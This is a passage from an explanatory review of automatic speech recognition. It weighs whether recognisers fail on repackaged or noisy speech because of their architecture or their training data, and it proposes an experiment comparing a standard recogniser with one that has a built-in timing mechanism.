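Developers now routinely train on distorted speech. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes how IBM varies the speed of each recording from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal, trains on clean and distorted versions together, and then blends the new weights with the old ones to preserve accuracy on clean speech. These speed changes are far smaller than the threefold compression in the repackaging experiments.

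### Architecture or training data

Adolfi and colleagues blame the architecture for recognisers' failure on repackaged speech. The opposing view is that recognisers fail mainly because they have not trained on enough similar speech.

Progress on noisy speech is hard to explain if architecture is the main obstacle. Larger versions of Whisper have since matched or beaten human listeners in many kinds of noise, although Whisper has the same basic design as Fairseq S2T, one of Adolfi and colleagues' four models. Adolfi and colleagues thought that their models' trouble with noise also reflected a fundamental weakness of the architectures. Whisper is bigger than Fairseq S2T and its developers trained it on hundreds of times as much speech, but it has no brain-like rhythms. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* describes modern systems trained on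 millions of hours of speech as ranging from normal to mildly impaired compared with human listeners.

In-context examples can improve a recogniser's performance on unfamiliar speakers without any change to its design. This also weakens the case for the architectural view, though it doesn't show that such examples could overcome every kind of distortion.

The data explanation does not easily account for how narrowly training transfers. People understand speech with short reversed segments the first time they hear it, whereas training Qwen2.5-Omni on noisy speech helped little when the type of noise changed. People also need much less experience, as AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* points out. Whisper's original training speech would take more than 77 years to play nonstop.

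Metamers are also hard to explain by a lack of training data. Feather and colleagues tested image networks trained on larger datasets, and people still could not recognise the networks' late-stage metamers. Nobody seems to have run the same test on a speech recogniser trained on as much data as Whisper. More text training may not help either if it makes a model rely more on expected words. That reliance is one possible explanation for why Gemini reported fewer mispronunciations in longer passages on PEDBench.

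The evidence suggests that models fail on noisy speech because of their training and scale rather than a fundamental limit of the architecture. It is still unclear whether the same is true of repackaged speech, because Adolfi and colleagues tested only older models and did not train them on it.

An experiment could compare a standard recogniser with one that has a built-in timing mechanism, such as the syllable-tracking rhythms in Ghitza's model, Tempo. Both would train on the same amount of speech, and a second copy of each would also train on repackaged speech. The researchers would then test all four on new compression factors and packet lengths, and on speech with regular interruptions.

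If the standard recogniser recovered at the new settings, that would suggest it had failed for lack of experience. If it improved only at the settings used in training, it would have learned those patterns but not how to handle repackaging in general. If the recogniser with the timing mechanism were the only one to recover without training on repackaged speech, that would strongly support Adolfi and colleagues. If both eventually recovered but the standard one needed far more examples, the architecture would affect how much data a recogniser needs, not whether it can learn the task.
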